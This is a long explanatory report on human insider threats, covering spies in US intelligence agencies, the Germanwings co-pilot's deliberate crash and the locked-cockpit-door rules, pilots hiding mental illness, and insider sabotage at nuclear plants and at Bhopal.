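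In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified Hanssen. According to ClearanceJobs, the information came from within the Russian intelligence services and included a recording of "Ramon", the name Hanssen used with the KGB, and his colleagues recognised the voice. The FBI offered him a senior job at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily, and arrested him on 18 February 2001 after he left a package for the Russians. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence, and the FBI cleared Kelley.

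### Aldrich Ames and the money

Ames spied from inside the CIA, where he monitored the recruitment of Soviet officials. He therefore knew which Soviets had agreed to help the Americans, including some who might one day have helped to expose him. In April 1985 he walked into the Soviet Embassy in Washington and identified several of these agents. By the time the FBI arrested him in February 1994, he had betrayed more than 100 operations and more than 30 agents. At least ten of the people he exposed were executed.

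Aldrich Ames was a careless spy. He was often drunk at work and failed to file required reports, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994), which was prompted by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994). He spent large sums of cash on a car, a house and home improvements. He also passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was working for Moscow. Managers doubted his trustworthiness, yet the CIA widened his computer access, and when he logged on one day he was surprised to find the files on double agents.

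Ames's money helped expose him. In 1991 the CIA and FBI formed a joint team to find out who could have caused the loss of operations in the 1980s. CIA investigators went through currency records and bank accounts and found that Ames had received $1.3 million from unexplained sources, which gave the FBI grounds to investigate him. Even so, the team's final report of March 1993 listed him among 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations, without singling him out. The FBI arrested him eleven months later.

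### Ana Montes, who did not do it for money

Ana Montes worked on Cuba as an analyst, not a spy-catcher, at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005), Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She joined the DIA the next year. Unlike most known insiders, she turned before she got the job, and the agency's checks on applicants missed it.

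She spied because she thought American policy towards Cuba was wrong, and the review's section on her recruitment is headed "Moral Imperatives Justify Treason". She had no unexplained wealth, which made her harder to catch by the method that had worked on Ames.

Montes was also good at her job. George Tenet, then the deputy director of central intelligence, gave her a certificate of distinction. A colleague had reported his doubts about her to the agency's security staff years before her arrest, but nothing came of it. The Washington Times (2003) dates the first suspicion to 1994 and reports that it led nowhere because neither the DIA nor the FBI could then prove she was a spy. By most accounts, the case revived because intercepted Cuban messages had led the FBI to look for an unidentified agent. A DIA investigator who had interviewed Montes after the colleague's report realised that the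 clues fitted her.

The Pentagon's inspector general called the investigation a model of efficiency from the time it had a suspect, but finding one took about fifteen years. It is hard to judge what went wrong before then because the government blacked out most of the main findings in the public version.

The FBI arrested Montes on 21 September 2001. She pleaded guilty the following March and received 25 years. Officials considered her so damaging partly because she could influence American policy as well as pass on secrets. She leaked the identities of American spies, among other information, according to a Reuters report reposted by the Center for a Free Cuba (2023). The Bureau of Prisons released her early, in January 2023.

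### Nathan Laatsch, of the Insider Threat Division

On 29 May 2025 the FBI arrested another DIA employee, Nathan Laatsch, a 28-year-old IT specialist with a Top Secret clearance. He worked with the agency's Insider Threat Division, the unit responsible for spotting disloyal colleagues.

In March 2025 Laatsch emailed an offer of classified information to what he thought was a friendly foreign government. The FBI began its operation after a tip that same month, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. An undercover agent replied in the foreign government's place. News reports have identified the country as Germany, though the court documents do not name it, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*.

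Laatsch copied the secrets by hand at his desk and carried the notes out of the building, sometimes in his socks or lunchbox. Copying by hand leaves no record of a download or print job, although there is no proof that he chose the method for that reason. On 1 May he left a thumb drive in a park in Arlington, Virginia, with nine documents on it, eight of which contained Top Secret material. Later that month he copied more, and agents arrested him after he transferred the second batch.

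The insider threat officer told the undercover agent that he was interested in citizenship and did not need "material compensation", though he was not opposed to it. Townhall's *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026) quotes one senior official who spoke of the officer's animus towards the American government and another who spoke of personal gain.

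The Justice Department announced on 27 August 2026 that Laatsch had pleaded guilty to transmitting national defence information to a foreign government. Gokmen (2026) reports in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* that the maximum penalty is life in prison and that sentencing is due on 27 January 2027. Under the plea agreement, Laatsch will recommend at least 11 years and prosecutors no more than 18, but the judge will decide.

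### Who caught them

| Spy | Detection lag | Motive | Known damage | Manner of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | About 21 years, with long breaks | Money, excitement, self-regard | Dozens of sources named, at least three of them executed; about 6,000 pages | Information from inside Russian intelligence |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | 8 to 9 years | Money | More than 100 operations and 30 agents betrayed; at least ten deaths | Joint inquiry into lost agents, then his bank records |
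| Ana Montes, DIA | 15 to 16 years | Conviction | Defence secrets and some spies' identities; influence on policy | Intercepted messages, then a DIA investigator's memory of an old report |
| Nathan Laatsch, DIA | Less than a month | Citizenship, hostility to his government | Top Secret notes, delivered to an FBI agent | A tip |

In these cases, knowing the monitoring system could help a spy, but the spies who knew it best were not always the hardest to catch. Hanssen's knowledge clearly helped him, since he could search for his own name and knew when a new hunt had begun. But Montes lasted about fifteen years without working in counter-intelligence, while Laatsch lasted a few weeks despite working in the unit that looked for people like him. Hanssen was also often reckless. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that he had escaped detection because the FBI's security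 was so poor, and rejected the idea that he was a "master spy".

Routine checks exposed none of the four. Ames passed his polygraphs. The DIA reinvestigated Montes in 1991, and the FBI reinvestigated Hanssen in 1996, when his referees gave conflicting accounts of his finances that nobody tried to reconcile. Ames is the clearest success for an internal inquiry, but that inquiry began only after the CIA had lost most of its Soviet agents. Hanssen's exposure depended on a source on the other side. Montes's exposure began with intercepted messages and ended with an investigator at her own agency, so it was partly external and partly internal. The tip about Laatsch probably came from someone who had seen his email, which would also make it external, but that is an inference.

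Four famous cases are too few to give a reliable proportion. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs cites 80 espionage convictions among federal employees and contractors between 1982 and 1999. The cases that led to long official inquiries were mostly those in which the ordinary checks had failed, because a spy whom an audit catches in his first month attracts much less attention.

Most of the evidence that exposed these people was out of their reach. Hanssen could search the FBI's files but not the KGB's, and Ames could not alter his bank's records. Similarly, the accountants at Société Générale had a copy of the data that Kerviel could not change. Hanssen's searches would have been the same kind of evidence if anyone else had reviewed them. The inspector general therefore recommended that the FBI audit its computers specifically for employees checking whether they were under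 investigation, and that it write rules to keep possible suspects out of espionage cases. The inspector general also recommended giving officers from the CIA and other agencies a senior post in the section that hunts for spies. In 2003 the FBI's audits still relied solely on the agents in charge of each case to review access to their own files.

Outside sources can fail too, because a mole who knows who they are can have them killed. Top Hat was in a position to tell the Americans about a spy in the FBI, and Hanssen named Top Hat to the GRU within about a year and a half of starting to spy.

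## The Germanwings co-pilot and the locked cockpit door

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the 27-year-old co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, flew an Airbus A320 into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board, including himself. For about three months he had hidden an illness that should have kept him from flying. A rogue trader or a spy has to deceive colleagues for months or years, which gives them many chances to catch him, but a pilot who decides to crash needs only a few minutes alone at the controls.

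The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents to improve safety, not to assign blame.

### Ten minutes

The aircraft left Barcelona for Düsseldorf at 9:00 UTC (10:00 in France) and levelled off at 38,000 feet at 9:27. Three minutes later the captain said he was leaving the cockpit and asked Lubitz to take over the radio. Less than half a minute after the door closed, Lubitz turned the altitude selector from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting an A320 accepts. The autopilot idled the engines and began the descent. Over the next few minutes he raised the target speed in steps to 350 knots, the highest he could select.

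Just over four minutes after the captain left, someone used the keypad outside to request entry, and a buzzer sounded in the cockpit for one second. Lubitz did not answer. The cabin crew's interphone rang four times. The voice recorder picked up knocking six times and a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened. In the last two minutes, it recorded noises like violent blows against the door. Controllers in Marseille called the flight eleven times, and a military controller called three times. The air force scrambled a fighter, which took off seven minutes after the crash.

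The investigators could hear Lubitz breathing until seven seconds before the impact at 9:41. His repeated changes to the speed make it hard to believe he had simply collapsed. The investigators also found small movements of his control stick in the last two minutes, too slight to disconnect the autopilot, and did not explain them.

The co-pilot seems to have practised that morning on the flight to Barcelona. While the same captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot set the altitude selector to 100 feet for three seconds, then to its maximum, then back to the assigned altitude. A minute and a half later he set it to 100 feet again and left it there for most of the next two minutes. He restored a normal value two seconds before the captain buzzed to return. The BEA thought that these actions might be a rehearsal. Nobody noticed them, because the aircraft was already descending on controllers'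 instructions and, in the autopilot mode in use, the changes did not alter its path. The aircraft was transmitting the selected altitude by radio, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

### A door that the person inside controls

Before September 2001, a determined passenger could break into most cockpits. After that month's hijackings, an American government team of designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants recommended strengthening the doors immediately. It judged the safety risks of stronger doors to be small compared with the risk of another hijacking. International rules then required large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that could withstand gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that either pilot could lock from their seat.

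On the Germanwings A320, crew members outside the cockpit had a keypad, and the pilots had a three-position switch that sprang back to the middle when they let go.

| Code entered outside | What the pilot does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Holds the switch at UNLOCK | The door opens |
| Normal | Nothing | The door stays locked |
| Emergency | Nothing for 15 seconds, while a buzzer sounds | The door unlocks for five seconds |
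| Either | Moves the switch to LOCK | The door stays locked and the keypad stops working for five minutes |

The designers planned for illness. If both pilots were unconscious, nobody would touch the switch, so a flight attendant with the emergency code could get in. But a pilot who is awake can always refuse entry, in case a hijacker forces the code out of a flight attendant. He can also select LOCK again at any time, which restarts the five minutes. Lubitz could therefore keep the captain out using the lock's normal functions.

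The recording contains one short buzz and no 15-second emergency signal. The switch is too quiet for the investigators to tell from the recording when the co-pilot used it, but they concluded that he had kept the door locked.

The same kind of door helped to save a JetBlue flight in March 2012. The captain began to talk incoherently about religion, told his first officer that they weren't going to Las Vegas, and then walked out of the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain who was on board. When the sick captain tried to get back in, passengers held him down. The door protects whoever is in the cockpit, and on this flight the pilots inside were fit to fly.

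According to the BEA, the people who wrote the rules had assumed that the threat came from outside the cockpit and had not fully considered one from within. The investigators looked at several ways to keep a pilot from being locked out, such as a fingerprint reader, a key he would carry, or a door placed behind the toilet so that he could stay in the secure area. They recommended none of these because each would weaken the protection against hijackers or add cost with little or no benefit to security, and they still considered an attack by passengers the greater danger.

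### From the first depression to the last sick note

Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, accepted 384 of 6,530 applicants for pilot training in 2008, after tests of ability and personality. Lubitz was one of them and received an unrestricted medical certificate that April. In August he fell into a severe depression, with suicidal thoughts, and in November he suspended his training. He and his psychiatrist made several "no suicide pacts".

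Lubitz declared his history of depression. In April 2009, when he was still ill, Lufthansa's aeromedical centre would not renew his medical certificate. In July his psychiatrist reported that he was "entirely healthy". A second psychiatrist, who worked for the centre, agreed after reading that report and telephoning Lubitz's psychotherapist. The centre then gave Lubitz, who had only just stopped taking medication, a certificate with a waiver that would lapse if the depression returned.

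German rules at the time let the centre decide on the waiver without referring the case to the national aviation authority, the LBA. Later European rules would have required the LBA to decide, but it would have seen the same documents, and the American authorities also certified him after reviewing his history in 2010. The larger weakness was probably that the waiver required neither regular psychiatric assessments nor more frequent examinations. Every year an examiner who knew about the depression talked to him, watched how he behaved, and passed him, the last time in July 2014.

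In December 2014 he began to complain of poor vision and sleeplessness. Several eye specialists found nothing physically wrong. The early months of 2015 went as follows:

- On 17 February one doctor signed him off work for eight days. Another referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist and prescribed sleeping pills.
- On 22 February he got another sick note, for three days, and on 24 February his psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant.
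- On 9 March a different doctor signed him off.
- On 10 March the doctor who had referred him suspected psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Two days later the same doctor signed him off for 19 days.
- On 16 March his psychiatrist prescribed more antidepressants and sleeping medication, and on 18 March yet another doctor signed him off for five days.

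Germanwings never received the co-pilot's sick notes of 17 February, 9 March and 12 March, the last of which covered the day of the crash. Its records show him on sick leave from 16 to 22 March, and he was back at work on the 23rd.

Doctors can't be sure what was wrong with Lubitz. His relatives and private doctors used their right to refuse to speak to the investigators. Most of the experts the BEA consulted thought the records fitted a psychotic depression, but they could not rule out other illnesses, including a personality disorder. The BEA called the crash "deliberate and planned", so Lubitz knowingly misused his access. But he had probably lost some of his grip on reality, which makes him a different kind of offender from Nick Leeson or Robert Hanssen.

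### Why nobody told the airline

Lubitz's doctors probably knew he was a pilot. Under Germany's criminal code, a doctor who unlawfully reveals a patient's secret faces up to a year in prison. The code also excuses someone who breaks a law to avert an imminent danger, if the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed. A doctor might have relied on this exception, but there was no guideline on when a sick pilot counted as an imminent danger, and nothing obliged the doctor to act. The investigators think the doctors assumed a patient with a sick note would stay at home.

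Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report a dangerously unfit pilot, but a pilot who expects to be reported may stop seeing doctors or stop telling them the truth. Lubitz saw at least six doctors in the last four months of his life, and he talked to them at least partly because they would keep what he said confidential.

European rules required Lubitz to stop flying and consult an aeromedical examiner if he fell ill or began regular medication between his yearly examinations. The BEA gave three possible reasons why he did not. His illness probably impaired his judgment, and he would have lost a career he had badly wanted. The third reason was money. He had borrowed about €41,000 towards his share of the training costs. If he became permanently unfit, his employer's insurance would pay him a one-off €58,799, which would roughly cover the cost of his training but none of his lost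 salary. He had no other cover, and in a December 2014 email he wrote that the waiver on his medical certificate was making it hard to buy any. So the restriction that regulators had imposed for safety also increased the money he stood to lose by admitting a relapse.

His colleagues saw little sign of a problem. In the three months before the crash he had six recorded periods of sickness and flew on 35 days. Pilots at a large airline rarely fly with the same person twice within a short period, and no one who flew with him reported a concern. His instructors had rated him above standard.

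The usual test of a pilot's fitness to fly also assumes that illness leaves a pilot helpless rather than hostile. The medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, calls it the "1% rule". The calculation starts from a tolerable rate of one fatal accident in ten million flying hours. Pilot failure may account for a tenth of those accidents, and illness for a tenth of pilot failures, which leaves one accident in a billion hours. Illness is most dangerous in the critical phases, which take up at most a tenth of a flight, so the tolerable rate of sudden illness is one in 100 million hours. If one pilot collapses, the other fails to take over at most once in 100 times, which raises the tolerable rate to one in a million hours. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so the tolerable risk is 1 per cent per pilot per year.

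The second pilot accounts for a factor of 100 in this calculation, but he is no help if the first has locked him out or is fighting him for the controls. The BEA therefore argued that the limit should be at least 100 times stricter, or 0.01 per cent a year, for a disorder that might lead a pilot to crash on purpose. It doubted that closer psychiatric assessment could achieve this.

### How many pilots have something to hide

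Regulators' records are a poor guide to pilots' mental health, because pilots know that honest answers may count against them. *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues, 2016) reported the results of an anonymous online questionnaire carried out after the Germanwings crash. Of the 1,848 airline pilots who answered the questions about depression, 233 (12.6 per cent) scored above the threshold for likely depression, and 75 (4.1 per cent) reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks.

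The threshold comes from a short screening questionnaire, so it is not a diagnosis. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a systematic review, found rates of depression between 1.9 and 12.6 per cent in studies of commercial pilots, with large differences between anonymous and identifiable surveys. The reviewers considered the survey by Wu and colleagues, which covered pilots from more than 50 countries, arguably the most accurate. Participation was voluntary, and they suspected that the survey's figure was still too low because severely depressed pilots might not reply. But pilots who had suffered from depression may equally have been keener to answer. *Aerospace medical association letter to the editor* (Scarpa, Sventek and colleagues, 2017) welcomed the survey and agreed that researchers knew too little about pilots' mental health. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron,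 Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) also used an anonymous questionnaire for its 1,220 pilots, because the risk of being declared unfit makes the subject hard to study.

Between 1992 and 1997, an American medical advice service took calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and recommended antidepressants. About 60 per cent said they would refuse the drugs and keep flying, and 15 per cent said they would take them without telling the regulator. Only a quarter planned to take sick leave and get treatment. Pilots who call an advice line may be unusually worried about their licences, so the share of all depressed pilots who would refuse or hide treatment could be lower.

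Depression is common, but almost none of these pilots went on to crash an aircraft deliberately, so such a survey measures how many pilots may be flying while ill, not how many are dangerous.

### Other crashes, from the clearest to the unexplained

The BEA searched its own and ICAO's databases back to 1980 and found 12 commercial flights on which a crew member deliberately crashed the aircraft, might have done so, or endangered the flight because of a mental disorder. The search excluded terrorism.

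The clearest precedent for Germanwings is LAM Mozambique flight 470, which crashed 16 months earlier, on 29 November 2013. The co-pilot went to the toilet and left the captain alone in the cockpit. Somebody then selected a lower altitude three times, and the aircraft descended on autopilot until it crashed in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board. The recording includes repeated knocking and calls from outside the cockpit. Investigators attributed the crash to the person they believed was the captain. A reinforced door had therefore probably already helped one pilot destroy his aircraft, and airlines kept using the doors as before.

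Investigators have also attributed two earlier crashes to captains whose co-pilots sat beside them but could not prevent the crashes. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the nose down just short of a Tokyo runway, and 24 people died. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew into the ground, killing 44.

EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in October 1999 with 217 people on board. The relief co-pilot was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected and the nose went down. The captain returned and tried to pull up, repeatedly asking the co-pilot to "pull with me", but the controls on the co-pilot's side stayed in the nose-down position. American investigators attributed the crash to the co-pilot's actions but could not say why he took them. Egypt's authorities rejected this and blamed a mechanical fault in the tail. The evidence of how the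 controls moved is strong, but no evidence settles what the co-pilot intended.

The case against a pilot is weaker for SilkAir flight 185, which dived into an Indonesian river in December 1997, killing 104 people. Both flight recorders had stopped, one after the other, before the dive. Indonesia's investigators found no technical explanation and reached no conclusion about the cause. American investigators thought a pilot had probably crashed the plane on purpose, while a Los Angeles jury in 2004 blamed a faulty part in the rudder system.

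China Eastern flight 5735, which dived into a hillside in March 2022 with 132 people on board, does not belong on a list of pilot suicides, at least for now. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that American officials thought somebody in the cockpit had put the plane into the dive. Two years after the crash, China's aviation regulator said it had found nothing wrong with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather, and did not give a cause.

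Air India flight 171 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025 and killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. Its two fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart. According to TRT World's *Investigation reveals Air India jet's engines lost fuel just before crashing*, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The investigators' preliminary report assigned no blame. The crew moved both switches back within seconds, but according to Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026), the aircraft was far too low for the engines to recover. In 2018 the American regulator had warned that the locks on such switches might disengage. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections, because they were voluntary.

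In June 2026, *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026), from AVweb, reported that investigators were still analysing the engines. In late July, the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism of the fuel switches and were still examining the unit that houses the thrust controls, according to *Air India Crash* (2026), from the news agency IANS. The article also reported that the final report was nearly complete. There was still no full report on 3 August, according to *Indien* (2026), a German aviation news article. If the locks were sound, one mechanical explanation is less likely, but that does not show which pilot moved the switches or whether anybody meant to.

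### Two people in the cockpit, and then one again

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot left to use the toilet, a flight attendant would come in.

The flight attendant doesn't need to know how to fly. She can open the door from the inside, which would have let the captain back in on flight 9525. The BEA also thought her presence might interrupt the narrow, fixed thinking common in people about to kill themselves. Lubitz acted only when he was alone, on both flights, and the pilots suspected in the LAM and EgyptAir crashes also began when they were alone in the cockpit. In October 2023 an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat of Alaska Airlines flight 2059 tried to shut down the engines, but the two pilots on duty stopped him and all 84 people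 on board survived. In the Japanese and Moroccan crashes, however, a second trained pilot was present and failed to prevent the crash.

Critics objected that the rule gave more people access to the cockpit. An EASA task force reported in July 2015 that airlines in many countries already followed the practice and that it knew of no incident the practice had caused. The task force wanted to keep the recommendation and review it after a year. A German task force also thought the rule increased safety, but the unions for pilots and flight attendants disagreed and suggested that it could be abolished.

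The unions largely got their way. In 2016 EASA stopped recommending the practice to everyone and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped it. The airlines argued that it had not made flying safer and that the door opened more often, for longer, and in a routine a hijacker could predict. That is a real drawback, but nobody has shown that it outweighs the benefit. Deliberate crashes and cockpit hijackings are now both so rare that a year or two without either proves very little.

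### Making it cheaper to admit an illness

Most of the experts consulted after the crash advised against giving every pilot a thorough psychiatric examination each year. Sudden psychosis is rare and hard to predict, patients can hide their symptoms, and such examinations would ground healthy pilots while they waited for results. The BEA recommended closer follow-up only for pilots with a history of mental illness. It also recommended measures to reduce the financial loss to pilots who lose their licences, and clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality. It asked regulators to adopt these proposals together because adopting only some could do harm, as when stricter examinations without better insurance give sick pilots more reason to lie.

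European rules adopted in 2018, which have applied since February 2021, require a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for an airline. Airlines must also give pilots access to a confidential support programme. The rules do not require private doctors to report pilots. Germanwings pilots already had support programmes in 2015, and the investigators found no sign that Lubitz had used them.

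Regulators have also allowed pilots to keep flying during some kinds of treatment. Australia has let pilots take certain antidepressants since 1987. A study covering about ten years compared 481 Australian aviation staff who had taken them with a similar group who had not. Those who had taken antidepressants had 18 accidents and 113 lesser incidents, compared with 15 and 131 in the other group, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* describes similar changes in the United States and in Europe, where pilots with depression now have more treatment options. In 2024 an expert committee advising the American regulator recommended further steps to let pilots disclose therapy and mild conditions without long suspensions.

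If a doctor finds an operator at one of its nuclear plants unfit, the French electricity company EDF offers him another job at the same salary. Its doctors told the BEA they were confident they would hear about anyone who was ill, though they had no figures to prove it. French train drivers, who may lose income if found unfit, appear to have been much less willing to tell their employer about illness, judging by the accounts of a railway doctor and a manager who admitted that drivers were rather worried about their medical examinations.

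## Sabotage by staff at nuclear plants and laboratories

Sabotage at a nuclear plant or laboratory is rarely explained as quickly as the Germanwings crash, when a French prosecutor could say within two days who had been at the controls and what he had done. The damage may not be found for days, dozens of people may have had a good reason to be there, and sometimes nobody can tell whether the damage was deliberate.

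### Why plants are exposed

A reactor needs constant maintenance, so operators, fitters, inspectors and contractors have to work close to vital equipment. Camp and Williams explain in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation* that these people can choose a target, test the security measures and take their time, and that colleagues are slow to suspect them.

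Some safety equipment also makes sabotage easier. The shaft of a large steam turbine, which drives the plant's generator, spins on a film of flammable oil. Some plants therefore have a valve that lets staff dump the oil quickly if there is a fire. The valve has to be easy to reach and open in an emergency, which also makes it easy for a saboteur to use.

Sabotage can also look like ordinary wear or a mistake. Coolant in a diesel engine's oil may come from a failed seal, and a valve may be open because somebody forgot to close it. Damage is especially easy to hide in standby equipment, which sits idle most of the time. A ruined generator may seem fine until the next test, or until the plant loses power and needs it.

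In the early 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, counted 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 operating reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980. Bunn and Sagan, who cite the figure, say the NRC attributed most of them to insiders. That is between four and five acts a year, though the true number could be lower if some were accidents, or higher if staff mistook sabotage for breakdowns. Camp and Williams say that few cases of nuclear sabotage ever become public, partly because operators fear embarrassment and a loss of public confidence.

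### The turbine at Doel

On 5 August 2014 somebody opened the oil valve by hand at Doel 4, a reactor near Antwerp, Belgium. According to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, about 65,000 litres of oil drained away in 37 minutes. The reactor shut down automatically, but the turbine could not stop in time and its shaft seized. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that the saboteur had turned round the sign on the valve so it still read "closed".

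The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the damage did not affect the reactor. An early estimate put the repairs at €30 million, but BRF gives a total of just under €140 million for repairs and lost output. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, a training presentation by Bunn and Sagan (2018), puts the damage at about $200 million, close to BRF's figure at the exchange rate of the time. According to *Doel 4*, a statement by the operator Electrabel, about 600 people worked on the repair. The plant restarted on 19 December.

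Within a week of the shutdown of Doel 4, the Belgian nuclear regulator thought a worker had probably caused it deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). There had also been two attempts to sabotage pumps in the weeks before. The worker was hard to find because there was no camera near the valve and there were very many suspects. The plant had not systematically limited each employee's badge to the areas where they worked. One witness described a white man in dark clothes and glasses or safety goggles, but the police never traced him.

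Investigators first focused on terrorism. They had some reason to, because Ilyass Boughalab, a man with access to a vital area of the plant, had gone to Syria in late 2012 to fight for a terrorist group. He had passed a security review in 2009. But he had left long before anybody tampered with the valve, and no group ever claimed responsibility. The police also considered an employee with a grudge against his managers. Investigators found glue in some of the plant's locks, which would fit that explanation but proves little.

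After seven years the investigating magistrate closed the inquiry without charging anyone. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reported that investigators were sure the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. The magistrate had raised objections against certain people, and federal prosecutors still had to decide whether these justified a trial. According to BRF, the authorities closed the file in 2022, and nobody has publicly established who did it or why.

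The plant therefore had to keep operating without knowing whether the saboteur still worked there. Alex Polfliet, a Flemish energy specialist who wrote a book about the case, has asked where the possible suspects are now and whether they still work in the same area. He also says the plant dismissed a number of staff over security concerns in the following months, reportedly about 60, some of whom seemed to have become radicalised. The newspaper L'Echo pointed out that Polfliet has spent much of his life in environmental organisations. The dismissals also don't show that any of these people opened the valve. But an employer who can't identify the culprit has to choose between keeping a possible saboteur and dismissing people who may have done nothing wrong.

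### The generator at San Onofre

In late October 2012, staff at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California found coolant in the oil system of a diesel generator. The generator was meant to help cool a reactor if the plant lost outside power. HuffPost's *San Onofre Nuclear Plant Investigating Possible Sabotage Of Safety System* reported that it would probably have malfunctioned if needed. There was no immediate danger, because both reactors had been shut down since January and the generator was out of service for maintenance.

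The Associated Press' *Possible generator tampering found at nuke plant* (2012) reports that Southern California Edison, which ran the plant, told the NRC about evidence of "potential tampering", but a spokeswoman said the evidence was not conclusive. Utility Dive reported that the company was looking into whether a disgruntled employee was responsible, during bitter negotiations between managers and the union. Bunn and Sagan describe the incident as apparent sabotage by an insider, probably meant to send managers a message.

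The evidence of sabotage is weaker at San Onofre than at Doel, because coolant can get into oil by accident, whereas it is very hard to open a valve and turn its sign round by mistake. Nobody has publicly proved that there was a saboteur at San Onofre.

### Bhopal and the missing saboteur

A company may have its own reasons for blaming a disaster on an insider. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid used to make pesticides, at a factory in Bhopal, India. The water reacted with the chemical, the tank overheated, and a cloud of gas drifted over the city. The state government counted nearly 3,800 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. The factory belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide.

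Union Carbide blamed a worker, and Ashok Kalelkar, of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, made its case at a London conference in 1988. He said a disgruntled worker who wanted to spoil the batch unscrewed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose to the opening. Witnesses said that the next morning the gauge was missing and a hose was running nearby. Kalelkar rejected the main rival explanation, that water had leaked in from pipes other workers had been washing that evening. He argued that the water would have had to pass several closed valves, and that a connecting pipe was dry when investigators later drilled into it.

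There are good reasons to be careful with the sabotage claim. Union Carbide had hired Arthur D. Little and was fighting the Indian government in court when Kalelkar spoke. Much of the evidence came from interviews held long after the leak. T. R. Chouhan, a former operator at the factory, disputed the story of the hose and blamed the plant's design and poor maintenance. No court has tried anyone for the alleged sabotage.

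Even if Kalelkar was right, sabotage would explain only how the water got in. Managers had switched off the refrigeration unit meant to keep the chemical cold, and a tower for burning off escaping gas was out of service. The tank was also fuller than the company's guidelines allowed. A worker who wanted to ruin a batch could not have killed thousands of people if these protections had been working. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven of the subsidiary's former managers of causing death by negligence. Union Carbide, which settled with the government for $470 million in 1989, still says sabotage was the cause.

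Union Carbide had an obvious interest in blaming a saboteur, because sabotage would make the company look more like a victim than a culprit. A nuclear operator may prefer not to find sabotage, because it suggests poor security and frightens people who live nearby. The sabotage at Doel is easier to believe because the regulator and the police, who didn't have to protect Electrabel's reputation, agreed with the company that it was sabotage.

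### Saboteurs who wanted an audience

Some saboteurs have wanted other people to know what they did. On 27 April 1979, two employees of the Virginia Electric and Power Company poured a caustic chemical over new fuel at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia. The company discovered this ten days later. The NRC's *Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979) reports that the plastic liners on 62 of 64 fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into a reactor) had been tampered with and that a white crystalline substance had been left on them. A preliminary analysis identified it as sodium hydroxide, or caustic soda.

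The two, William Kuykendall and James Merrill, were training to be reactor operators. Kuykendall told a local newspaper what they had done. They said they had wanted to dramatise safety problems at the plant, but the NRC investigated and refuted most of their claims, according to The Texas Observer (1981). The company had to clean the fuel but found no permanent damage, according to *Sabotage confession*, a news item from that June (Papers Past).

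At their trial in October 1979, the judge dismissed the charges of conspiracy and breaking and entering, along with a lesser charge of damage. He did so mainly because the company had authorised both men to enter the plant's vital areas without an escort, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-12A, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). The jury convicted them of intentionally damaging an electricity plant, and each got two years in prison, the minimum sentence.

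Rodney Wilkinson's attack on the Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa was more violent and had a political purpose. Wilkinson, a white South African fencing champion employed at the plant, was working with the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting the apartheid government. In December 1982 he detonated explosives on the steel lid of a reactor's pressure vessel. The plant had not yet started operating, so there was no radiation to release, and nobody was hurt. He later told the journalist David Beresford that he had worked at Koeberg before, taken its plans to the ANC, and then returned to the plant to carry out the attack. He escaped, partly by bicycle. The damage reportedly delayed the plant's opening by about 18 months.

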